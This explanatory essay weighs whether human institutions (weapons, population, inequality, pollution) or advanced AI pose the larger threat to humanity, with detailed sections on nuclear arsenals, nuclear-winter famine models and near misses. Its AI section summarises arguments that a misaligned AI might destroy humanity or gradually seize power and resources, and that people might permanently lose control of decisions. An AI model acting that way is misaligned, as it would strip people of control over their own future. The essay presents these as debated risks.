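# Are Human Institutions or Advanced AI the Larger Threat to Humanity?

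## What is being compared

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk look at events that could seriously harm people across the whole world, or even cause human extinction. Some of the hazards they list are natural, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Others are human-made, such as nuclear war, engineered disease, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. People who worry mainly about the human-made hazards disagree about whether the worst danger lies in how humans already run the planet or in advanced AI, which a small number of firms are still building.

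"Human institutions" means the states, armies, firms, markets and international bodies through which people run their shared affairs. "Advanced AI" means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work and can act with little supervision. Its most extreme form is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. The categories overlap because firms and states build the AI, but most people who debate which is the larger threat treat them as separate threats.

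### Four charges against human institutions

The simplest version of the claim is that humanity's present arrangements endanger it more than any machine will. It rests on four charges. The first is population pressure, meaning that there are more people than the soil, water and air can support for long at the rate they use them. The second is inequality, meaning that a minority holds so much of the wealth and power that the rest suffer the damage and cannot stop it. The third is weapons, meaning that states keep arsenals that could kill a large share of everyone alive. The fourth is pollution, meaning that industry and farming fill the air, water and land with waste, including the carbon dioxide that warms the climate.

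Few people press all four at once, but the physicist Henry Kendall came close. In *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, Kendall (1992) argued that people and the natural world were on a collision course. Some 1,700 scientists joined him, including most of the Nobel laureates in the sciences. He cited a United Nations estimate that the human population, then 5.4 billion, could reach 14 billion, and he listed acid rain, toxic runoff and greenhouse gases. He treated war mostly as a waste of money, over $1 trillion a year, and as something scarcity would cause. He wrote about poverty and rich countries' overconsumption, but said little about inequality as a danger in its own right.

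The Union of Concerned Scientists, whose board Kendall once chaired, still hosts the text, but under a note that criticises it. The organisation now objects that he focused on population and barely mentioned consumption by the wealthy, an emphasis it traces to colonialism and racism. So even people who blame human arrangements don't give the four charges equal weight, and the weights have changed over time. The broader environmental warning has kept its support. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017) renewed it in *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, which 15,364 scientists from 184 countries signed.

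Neither appeal was a reply to worries about AI, but later writers made the comparison directly. Kurt Cobb, who writes on energy and the environment, argued in *Dangers from future technologies* (Resilience, 2023) that existing technologies are already pushing humans towards extinction, and that existing warheads are enough to cause a nuclear winter. He also argued that societies may decay so far that the technologies people fear most never arrive, because AI depends on a vast working infrastructure. If that happens, advanced AI will be the smaller threat because it will never be built. But Cobb doesn't estimate how likely this is, and his claim about extinction goes well beyond the "vast human misery" of Kendall's warning.

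Others make narrower claims. The economist Nouriel Roubini argues in *Is AI Really the Biggest Threat* that human stupidity dominates the world far more than AI does. In *Fear humans not artificial intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Brad Love says people should attend to climate change and weapons of mass destruction before killer robots. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All* blames *Homo sapiens* for inequality and injustice, and names people who deliberately misuse AI as the most serious threat. In this last view, AI is part of the danger as a tool that people use.

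### Hawking on both sides

The physicist Stephen Hawking is probably the best-known person associated with the claim, but what he said is less one-sided than the way it is cited suggests. Scripps News recalls that in 2010 he told the broadcaster Larry King that humans were in danger of destroying themselves by "greed and stupidity". In a later interview, listed under 25 June in Yidio's *Ep 133. Larry King' Exclusive Conversation With Stephen Hawking* (2016), King asked whether things had improved. According to EcoWatch's *Stephen Hawking to Larry King*, Hawking answered that people had become no less greedy or stupid, that the population had grown by half a billion in six years, and that at this rate it would reach 11 billion by 2100. Asked for the biggest problem facing humanity "today", he named air pollution and rising carbon dioxide emissions.

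In the same interview, he said that governments seemed to be in an AI arms race. He added that a rogue system "could be difficult to stop", according to the Las Vegas Sun, and called for ethical design and safeguards. Fast Company Middle East's *AI isn't the threat*, which itself blames human ambition, recalls his earlier warnings, from 2014, about a superintelligent system that is very good at reaching goals that do not match ours.

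These exchanges cover population, pollution and AI. Weapons are mentioned only in connection with the arms race, and inequality doesn't come up. King asked about the problems of 2016, so Hawking's answer is poor evidence of how he would have ranked the dangers of the whole century.

### The claim about advanced AI

The opposing claim is that advanced AI could permanently end human control over the future, and that no other danger is both as far-reaching and as hard to reverse. The usual worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or the public intend. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the argument to look for gaps in it, describes two routes to disaster. AI might destroy humanity quickly, using technology or strategy that people cannot match. Or it might gradually gain power and resources, because it is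 better than people at getting them, until it controls the future.

Several people have explicitly ranked AI above other threats. In 2015 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", though he has since sounded more hopeful, as New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* notes. Replying to someone who thought a third world war was the bigger risk, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote that such a war might kill one or two billion people but would not wipe out humanity, while a bad AI could. Slashdot's *Are Unfriendly AI the Biggest Risk to Humanity* (2022) reproduces his post. Just after leaving Google's parent company, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said that AI could be a "more urgent" threat than climate change, in an interview for Reuters' *AI pioneer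 says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023).

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the text that people cite most often on this side, does not rank AI above other threats. In this single sentence, which the American non-profit released on 30 May 2023, the signatories ask the world to treat the mitigation of AI extinction risk as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They include Hinton, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two other leading AI developers. The climate writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, also signed, and the wording did not require them to consider their own subjects less dangerous. Leaders of Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

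Some critics reject even the parity between AI and pandemics or nuclear war. An ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* that COVID-19 had killed almost seven million people and that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably killed more than 200,000, while AI was nowhere near able to do such damage. This is a fair description of the record up to 2023, but the signatories were warning about future systems, and a low death toll from present ones is weak evidence about those. The ethicist also argued that AI lacks the judgement and the access to infrastructure for large-scale harm, but this holds only as long as AI systems stay as they were then.

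### What counts as a catastrophe

Buterin's reply shows that the comparison depends heavily on which outcome one has in mind. He was less concerned by a billion deaths than he would be by a smaller chance that no one survived. Scholars also have not agreed on terms. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, acknowledges that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition.

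A workable threshold comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated several global risks using the same definitions. (A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.) The organisers defined a **global catastrophe** as any event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million deaths at today's population. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history meets this threshold. By its figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the people then alive, but over decades. The 1918 influenza was fast enough but killed perhaps 3% to 6%. Some of the worst things human institutions have done therefore do not count as global catastrophes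 under this definition.

**Extinction** is the end of the human species. The XPT's organisers also counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction, so forecasters didn't have to predict whether a few people would survive.

**Existential catastrophe** is a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. As *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts, the idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 wrote of outcomes that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom later sorted these outcomes into four classes, summarised by Goff (2025): extinction; permanent stagnation, in which civilisation survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realization, in which it reaches maturity in an irreparably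 bad form; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity in a good form but is later ruined.

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" could include machines built on Earth. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* accepts the general point and would count new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity". On that reading, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if the AI that replaced people made something valuable of the future. Most people who fear AI would not find this reassuring. The definition above avoids the problem by counting every human extinction.

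**Disempowerment** is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not anyone dies.

Three imagined cases show how far these terms come apart.

| Case | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills a billion people | Yes, if they die within five years | No | Only if recovery never comes | No |
| A world dictatorship lasts for ever | Not unless it kills on that scale | No | Very probably | Yes, for all but the rulers |
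| A comfortable humanity no longer decides anything | No | No | Disputed | Yes |

The war would kill a billion people, about 12% of humanity, and leave more than seven billion alive. If most of the victims starved over ten years, that timing could put the war below the XPT threshold, though it would be no less terrible. Whether the war is existential depends on a distinction that *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) draws near the start of its survey of definitions. One can judge a catastrophe *ex post*, by how the future actually turns out, or *ex ante*, by what the event does to humanity's prospects at the time. If the survivors rebuilt after two centuries, having come very close to failing, the war would not be existential *ex post* but might be *ex ante*.

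A permanent dictatorship need not kill more people than other dictatorships do. It still counts as an existential catastrophe, as a flawed realization, although Goff concedes that what counts as "flawed" is subjective. Whether it counts as disempowerment is less clear. Humans remain in control, so the answer depends on whether "humanity" means the species or the people in it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a related objection to Bostrom, arguing that genocide already meets his definition because those who commit it want to eliminate some ways of being human for good. If so, states have attempted existential catastrophes more than once. However, the usual definition requires the loss of most of humanity's potential, and by its measure even the complete destruction of one people leaves most of that potential intact. Readers may reasonably count that against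 the definition.

In the last case, people live long and pleasant lives, but AI systems make every important decision and people cannot regain control. This involves no deaths and perhaps no identifiable date on which it happened. The essay in Scientific American describes a milder version, in which people hand over judgements about hiring or lending and slowly get worse at making them. That falls short of disempowerment as long as people can still reverse the choice. Once they cannot, the dispute is over what was lost. Greaves distinguishes a loss of potential from a loss of expected value (the average worth of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities). A future in which AI keeps people comfortable but in control of nothing important might have high expected value. Someone who thinks humanity's potential includes governing itself will still say that humanity has lost the potential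 that mattered.

The choice of outcome can change how much people disagree. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of AI sceptics and a group of worried forecasters stayed far apart on existential catastrophe but came closer on a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years.

### Four meanings of "larger threat"

The phrase "larger threat" is also ambiguous, which causes some of the disagreement. *The real AI nightmare*, a forum post, links to an essay which argues that "the real danger is us". One commenter objected to calling anything "the real" danger, because it sets up a conflict between aims that may be complementary. Such phrases are common, and people who use them may be answering any of four different questions.

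**Which has done more harm so far?** Historians and epidemiologists can study this question using the record of past events. The comparison with COVID-19 and Hiroshima belongs here, and Hawking's answer about the biggest problem "today" addresses a similar question.

**Which is more likely to cause a global catastrophe?** The historical record helps only partly, because so few events are severe enough to count and advanced AI is so new. Estimates have to rely on near misses, models of how a disaster would unfold, and forecasters' judgement.

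**Which is likelier to cause extinction?** A hazard that could kill hundreds of millions of people may still be very unlikely to kill the last few thousand, who may live on remote islands or have stores of food. Buterin's remark is about extinction, and he could be right even if the follower who feared a world war was right about the previous question. If one counts only people now alive, extinction would kill roughly eight times as many as a disaster that killed a billion. The gap is vastly greater if one also gives weight to all the people who would otherwise have lived later.

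**Which threat most deserves additional effort?** The 2023 signatories were speaking about priorities, and Hinton's "more urgent" suggests that he was too. Priority depends not only on the size of a threat but also on how much an extra million dollars, or an extra year of a good researcher's time, would lower the expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability). That reduction depends on how many people already work on the problem, whether their work can make a difference, and how soon it will be too late to act.

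The four questions may have different answers, so a person can consistently answer "human institutions" to one and "advanced AI" to another.

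## Weapons: the strongest charge against human institutions

Of the four charges, only the one about weapons involves something that could kill more than 10% of humanity within five years without any new invention. Population growth, inequality and pollution mostly do their damage over decades, whereas nuclear-armed states could do theirs in an afternoon with existing warheads, on the orders of a few people.

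Nuclear weapons exist, and some of them are ready to fire. The states that own them rely on deterrence, the threat of a devastating reply. Deterrence has to hold in every crisis, and nobody knows how likely it is to fail. If it fails on a large enough scale, most of the deaths would come from hunger, far from the targets, according to computer models that some physicists dispute.

### The arsenals in 2026

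Nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. About 2,400 are retired, nearly all American or Russian. That leaves 9,745 for possible use: about 4,400 in Russia, 3,700 in the United States, 620 in China, 290 in France, 225 in the United Kingdom, 190 in India, 170 in Pakistan, 90 in Israel and 60 in North Korea. An estimated 4,012 are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on high alert, meaning crews could launch them within minutes.

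The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that this was the ninth rise in a row. The latest rise is weaker evidence of an arms race than it looks, because Russia accounts for about 90 of the extra warheads, and Kristensen and Korda attribute most of those to a change in their own estimate of Russia's shorter-range weapons.

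Governments have cut the world total by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, when it was roughly 70,000 warheads. If human institutions are to blame for the weapons, they also deserve credit for this reduction. But SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the total will start rising in the coming years, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster.

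### Arms control after New START

The last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), the two largest arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and in 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he promised to respect the caps.

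Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump turned him down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), a critical editorial from the Arms Control Association. The American government wants a treaty that includes China, and China has long refused, saying its arsenal is much smaller.

On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set out no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable. All three countries had endorsed the same sentence about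 nuclear war in January 2022, shortly before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

In *The 700 Club*, the arms-control scholar Lewis (2026) proposes, as a modest next step, that each of the three countries pledge to keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers deployed. All three are already below that number, so none would have to make cuts, and satellites could do the counting. He concedes that the pledge would not limit warheads.

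It is hard to tell how much more dangerous the world became on 5 February. The caps still allowed each side 1,550 warheads, more than enough to destroy any country in a war. The treaty probably did more for safety by letting each side know what the other had. That knowledge is now eroding, and Kristensen and Korda can no longer check their estimates against official declarations. However, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that Russia and the United States still warn each other before certain missile launches, and that both run risk-reduction centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001 American officials used theirs to reassure the Kremlin that America's raised defences were not aimed at Russia. China has almost no such arrangements with the United States.

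### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Each year the magazine's board sets a clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself, with midnight representing destruction. On 27 January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been.

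The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the reasons for the Doomsday Clock's setting. Russia alluded to using nuclear weapons in its war against Ukraine. India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones and missiles in May 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June. New START was about to lapse with nothing to replace it. The Bulletin's board also cited record carbon dioxide levels, new biological dangers, the spread of AI through the armed forces and the rise of nationalistic autocracy.

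No formula turns 85 seconds into a probability, though people often quote the clock as a measurement. The board weighs several hazards together, so a move of four seconds can't show that the nuclear danger in particular has grown. The board's diagnosis is more useful for the comparison with AI. It blames a "failure of leadership" for every hazard on its list, including AI, which is close to what people mean when they call human institutions the larger threat.

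### From explosions to famine

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across many square kilometres. With enough fuel, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire that draws in air from all sides and drives smoke upwards. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash it out, so winds spread it around the globe and it dims the sun for years. The land cools and gets less rain, growing seasons shorten, and harvests fail even in countries that had no part in the war.

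In 2022, a team of ten climate, crop and fishery researchers traced this chain from soot to food supply for six hypothetical wars of different sizes. The five smaller wars are between India and Pakistan. In the largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and warheads also hit China. Each war lasts a week, and every warhead hits an urban target. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

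| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

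The team fed the simulated weather into models of maize, rice, soybeans, wheat and marine fish, and calculated how many calories each country would have left. With 5 million tonnes of soot, crop calories fell by 7% over the first five years, which is worse than any shortfall since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, they fell by about 90% three to four years after the war. Fishing could not make up the loss, because the world's crops weigh 24 times as much as its wild catch.

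The second row of the table implies that 250 warheads of roughly Hiroshima's size would kill about 980 million people, or 15% of the 6.7 billion in the model, which counts as a global catastrophe. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them. If the model is right, two states with under 4% of the world's usable warheads could cause a global catastrophe on their own.

The famine figures also depend on how people behave. The team assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat half the grain previously fed to animals, and that each country gives a survival ration to as many of its people as it can and nothing to the rest. If countries shared food equally instead, there would be enough for everyone after the smallest war. If people also ate all the crops now grown for livestock and wasted nothing at home, there would be enough even with 47 million tonnes of soot. In the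 India–Pakistan scenarios, then, how many people starved would depend on governments and markets. This makes the numbers less certain but hardly clears human institutions of blame. Several governments restricted food exports during the far milder price crisis of 2007–08, so it is fair to assume that trade would stop.

The bottom row is best read as a high-end case because it involves 4,400 warheads used against urban areas. That is more than the 4,012 that all nine nuclear-armed states have deployed, and in a real war Russia and the United States would aim many of theirs at missile silos and remote bases. But many real warheads are bigger than 100 kilotons, and some American ones reach 455 kilotons.

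### The dispute over soot

These famine estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about that. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, simulated a 100-warhead war between India and Pakistan. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low, where rain removes it within weeks, and the climate hardly changed. Alan Robock, a leading nuclear-winter researcher, and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos group had modelled a suburb with too little fuel for a firestorm. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the effect depended on the amount of fuel. Soot from densely packed fuel rose high enough to cool the planet for several years, but it soon washed out if the fuel was sparse.

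The main question is how well a modern city burns. Concrete buildings may burn less readily than the wooden houses of Hiroshima, and rubble can keep the material beneath it from burning. But cities now also hold vast amounts of plastic and fuel, which make very sooty smoke.

Real fires provide only a partial test of the models. In 1991, some scientists expected smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells to disrupt the climate well beyond the Gulf. They were wrong because the smoke stayed low, but scattered wells are a poor stand-in for a burning city. Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, as the models predict. It stayed up for months. These wildfires are good evidence that soot can lift itself this way, but weak evidence about the amounts involved in a war, because they sent up at most 20,000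 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount for the smallest war in the table.

If the sceptics are right and there is no nuclear winter, the largest war would still kill 360 million people directly. That is about 5% of humanity, short of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The war would reach the threshold if radioactive fallout and the loss of electricity, medicine, fertiliser and trade killed as many people again. That seems quite possible after the destruction of seven major economies, though the team did not model it. A regional war without a nuclear winter would probably stay well below the threshold.

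### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for days, the batteries were low, and the temperature inside had passed 45°C. Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-interception team on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, talked him out of it, and the boat surfaced.

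Arkhipov gave a different account, in which the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it and fired tracer rounds, and he realised in time that they were signalling. Another captain from the same mission doubted that Savitsky would have fired at all. Nobody disputes that the exhausted crew had a nuclear weapon aboard and could not contact Moscow. Four such submarines had sailed towards Cuba, and Arkhipov was on only one of them.

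The second case involved a machine's mistake. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high because three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system, so he reported a false alarm before ground radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He later said he had been far from sure. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

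Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and radar would soon have shown no incoming missiles, so some historians think this case came less close to nuclear war than its fame suggests. In both cases, though, the outcome depended on how one officer read an ambiguous signal within minutes. As far as outsiders can tell, officers still make that judgement. Kristensen and Korda say analysts assume that AI mainly has support roles in nuclear command.

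### What near misses say about probability

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and for the first four of those years only the United States had any. That leaves about 77 years in which a nuclear exchange was possible and did not happen. If the risk of an exchange had been 4% every year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would also have been only 4%, so a constant risk much above 4% a year is hard to believe. At an annual risk of 1%, the chance of avoiding one would have been 46%, and at 0.1% it would have been 93%. The record is reasonably consistent with both of these lower risks, although one is ten times the other.

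Near misses seem to offer a way around this. One can estimate the annual chance of war by multiplying the yearly rate of serious near misses by the chance that each one ends in war. With one near miss every ten years, the annual chance is 1% if one in ten leads to war and 0.1% if one in a hundred does. The historical record gives a rough idea of the rate, which is probably too low because governments keep such events secret. It provides almost no evidence of how likely a near miss is to end in war. An optimist can take Petrov's story as proof that human checks work, while a pessimist can respond that a different officer might have been on duty.

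A selection effect also partly explains the clean record. If one of these incidents had ended in a war that destroyed organised society, few people would be left to study it. The effect is weaker for wars that leave billions alive. Conditions also change. The satellites of 1983 are no longer in use, but Matt Korda warns in SIPRI's release that leaders of authoritarian states may not get accurate data in a crisis.

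Near misses therefore show that complacency is unjustified, because war could have started without anyone wanting it, in ways that deterrence does nothing to prevent. They aren't enough to calculate the probability of war, and anyone who gives a figure has used judgement to estimate the missing factor.

### From an annual chance to a chance by 2100

A small annual chance adds up. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one war is whatever remains:

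P = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5% each year, a figure assumed for illustration, the chance of at least one nuclear war in the 74 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100 would be about 31% (1 − 0.995^74 ≈ 0.31).

That is the chance of a nuclear war, and many nuclear wars would fall short of a global catastrophe. If one in three would cause one, the annual chance of a catastrophe is about 0.17%, and the chance by 2100 is about 12%. The formula also assumes that the risk never changes. If states managed their arsenals better and the annual chance of war fell from 0.5% to 0.05% after 25 years, the chance of a war by 2100 would be about 14% instead of 31%.

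### Catastrophe or extinction

In the largest modelled war, about a billion people are still alive and fed at the end of the second year. The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so something else would have to kill all but one in every 200,000 of those survivors. Geography makes that unlikely. Fallout is worst near the explosions. In the model, Australia keeps much of its food supply because its wheat copes with the cooler weather, and New Zealand also does better than most countries, though both might face large numbers of refugees. The soot clears after about a decade, and the species would survive if people lasted that long in only a few places. The XPT's forecasters also thought nuclear extinction far less likely than a nuclear catastrophe.

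The opposing argument starts from what the model leaves out. Its count stops after two years, although the cold lasts longer. It omits ozone damage, which would expose survivors to more ultraviolet light as the sky cleared, as well as epidemics, later wars, and the loss of the fuel and spare parts that modern farming needs. Any of these could kill hundreds of millions more. But the argument lacks a reason to think that they would reach every island and remote valley, and without one, extinction remains possible but unlikely.

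A war could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never recovered. They would have books, tools and plenty of scrap metal, which the first farmers lacked. But earlier generations have burned most of the easily reached coal and oil, and no one knows whether a society could industrialise again without it. In the worst modelled case, almost three times as many people die as in Buterin's upper guess for a world war, but his conclusion about extinction still looks sound.

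### State biological weapons

A contagious disease could spread even to places where crops would survive a nuclear winter, because travellers can carry it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and went on to run a vast secret programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its military laboratories in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat for over a decade. The deaths stayed local because anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but a contagious agent might have spread further.

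States have a strong reason not to use contagious weapons on purpose, since the disease could spread to their own people. An accident in a secret laboratory may therefore be the greater danger. The Bulletin's board says concern about state programmes has deepened as international norms have weakened, but it gives this only one sentence and names no country. There is no public count of biological weapons comparable to SIPRI's count of nuclear warheads, so any estimate of how likely a state is to start a pandemic rests on much less evidence than estimates of nuclear risk.

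## Population, inequality and pollution

Unlike the charge about weapons, the charges about population, inequality and pollution involve slow damage, so each requires an explanation of how that damage could become a catastrophe. People might degrade something they depend on, such as soil or a stable climate, until it suddenly fails. Or the damage might act as a **risk multiplier**, a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely or worse without causing one by itself.

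### Population: from Malthus to overshoot

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus made the classic argument that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while farmers can at best add the same fixed amount to the food supply in each such period. At those rates, he calculated, population would grow 512-fold in 225 years and food only tenfold. He expected hunger, disease, war and late marriage to prevent such population growth by holding numbers down to what the land could feed, which would keep most people poor.

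By 2023 there were about eight billion people, and on average they ate better than people had in 1798. Malthus had underestimated how much food farmers could grow, and he had not foreseen that parents would choose to have fewer children as they grew richer and more of their children survived.

Ecologists have a version of the argument that this history doesn't refute. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. The reindeer had no predators and a thick mat of lichen to eat, and by 1963 there were about 6,000. But they had depleted the lichen, which takes decades to grow back, and after one hard winter only 42 were left. A population can grow far beyond what its surroundings can support while it has a stock to use up. Humans are also using up stocks. Farmers in north-west India and on the American Great Plains pump groundwater faster than rain replaces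 it, and about half of humanity depends on nitrogen fertiliser made mostly from natural gas and coal. On this view, our ability to feed eight billion people shows only that the stocks have lasted so far.

### Ehrlich's famines

The best-known modern forecast came from the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s whatever governments did, and he was especially pessimistic about India.

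Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people in places such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, roughly a hundredth of the number Ehrlich forecast. Plant breeders, including the American Norman Borlaug, had developed short-stemmed wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The world's population has more than doubled since Ehrlich wrote, but the food available per person has grown by about a quarter.

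The worst famine of the century had already happened when his book came out, and overpopulation did not cause it. Perhaps 30 million people starved in China between 1959 and 1961, after officials reported imaginary harvests and the government took grain from the villages based on those reports. The economist Amartya Sen later argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because voters would punish its rulers at the next election. If he is right, famine is better evidence of the danger from particular governments than of the danger from overpopulation. China's famine killed about 1% of humanity, well below the 10% that counts as a global catastrophe.

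Ehrlich also lost a famous bet with the economist Julian Simon, who wagered in 1980 that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would be cheaper in real terms ten years later. All five were. Simon was partly lucky, because economists who later checked every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Ehrlich's defenders can also point to Borlaug, who warned when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that the new crops had provided only a temporary reprieve, perhaps thirty years, though it has now lasted more than fifty.

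*The Limits to Growth* (1972) described a computer model, built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. When the researchers ran it with no change of policy, industry and then population collapsed during the twenty-first century. Around 2020, the analyst Gaya Herrington compared later versions of the model with real data and found that two scenarios fitted well, one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which new technology prevents it. The two scenarios had barely diverged by then, so the good fit is little help in telling which is more likely.

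### How many people, and how much each uses

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN projected a decade earlier and far below the 14 billion in Kendall's warning. The UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years before.

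The world therefore has to feed about a quarter more people over the next sixty years, having fed a population that more than doubled over the last sixty. The difficulty is where the additional people will live. The populations of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia will probably double between 2024 and 2054, and a UN official quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* expects rapid growth to increase the investment that such countries need to end hunger. This is a serious problem for them, but if the world has enough food overall, other countries can choose to relieve a local food crisis.

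Ehrlich himself helped to popularise a formula that shows why a headcount is a poor measure of pressure on the planet. With the physicist John Holdren, he described environmental impact as

I = P × A × T

where *P* is population, *A* is affluence (consumption per person) and *T* is the damage that each unit of consumption does. The demographer Frank Swiaczny, interviewed in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, attributes about half of the world's resource use to the richest tenth of people and less than 10% to the poorer half. On those figures, if the poorer half doubled in number and each person consumed no more than now, total use would rise by less than 10%. The richest tenth could cause the same increase by consuming a fifth more each.

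Swiaczny also reports that experts think the Earth could feed 10.3 billion people under the best conditions, but not under present ones. Farming and diets have to change, and both depend on firms, markets and governments. Population size still matters, because most of the poorer half hope to become richer, and once they do, each extra person will use much more. However, criticism of population pressure has largely become criticism of consumption, as the Union of Concerned Scientists conceded in its note on Kendall.

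### The opposite worry

Women had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, barely above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population steady. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and territories, and China's could fall by more than half by 2100. Some people now see population decline as the greater danger. Elon Musk has called population collapse a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming.

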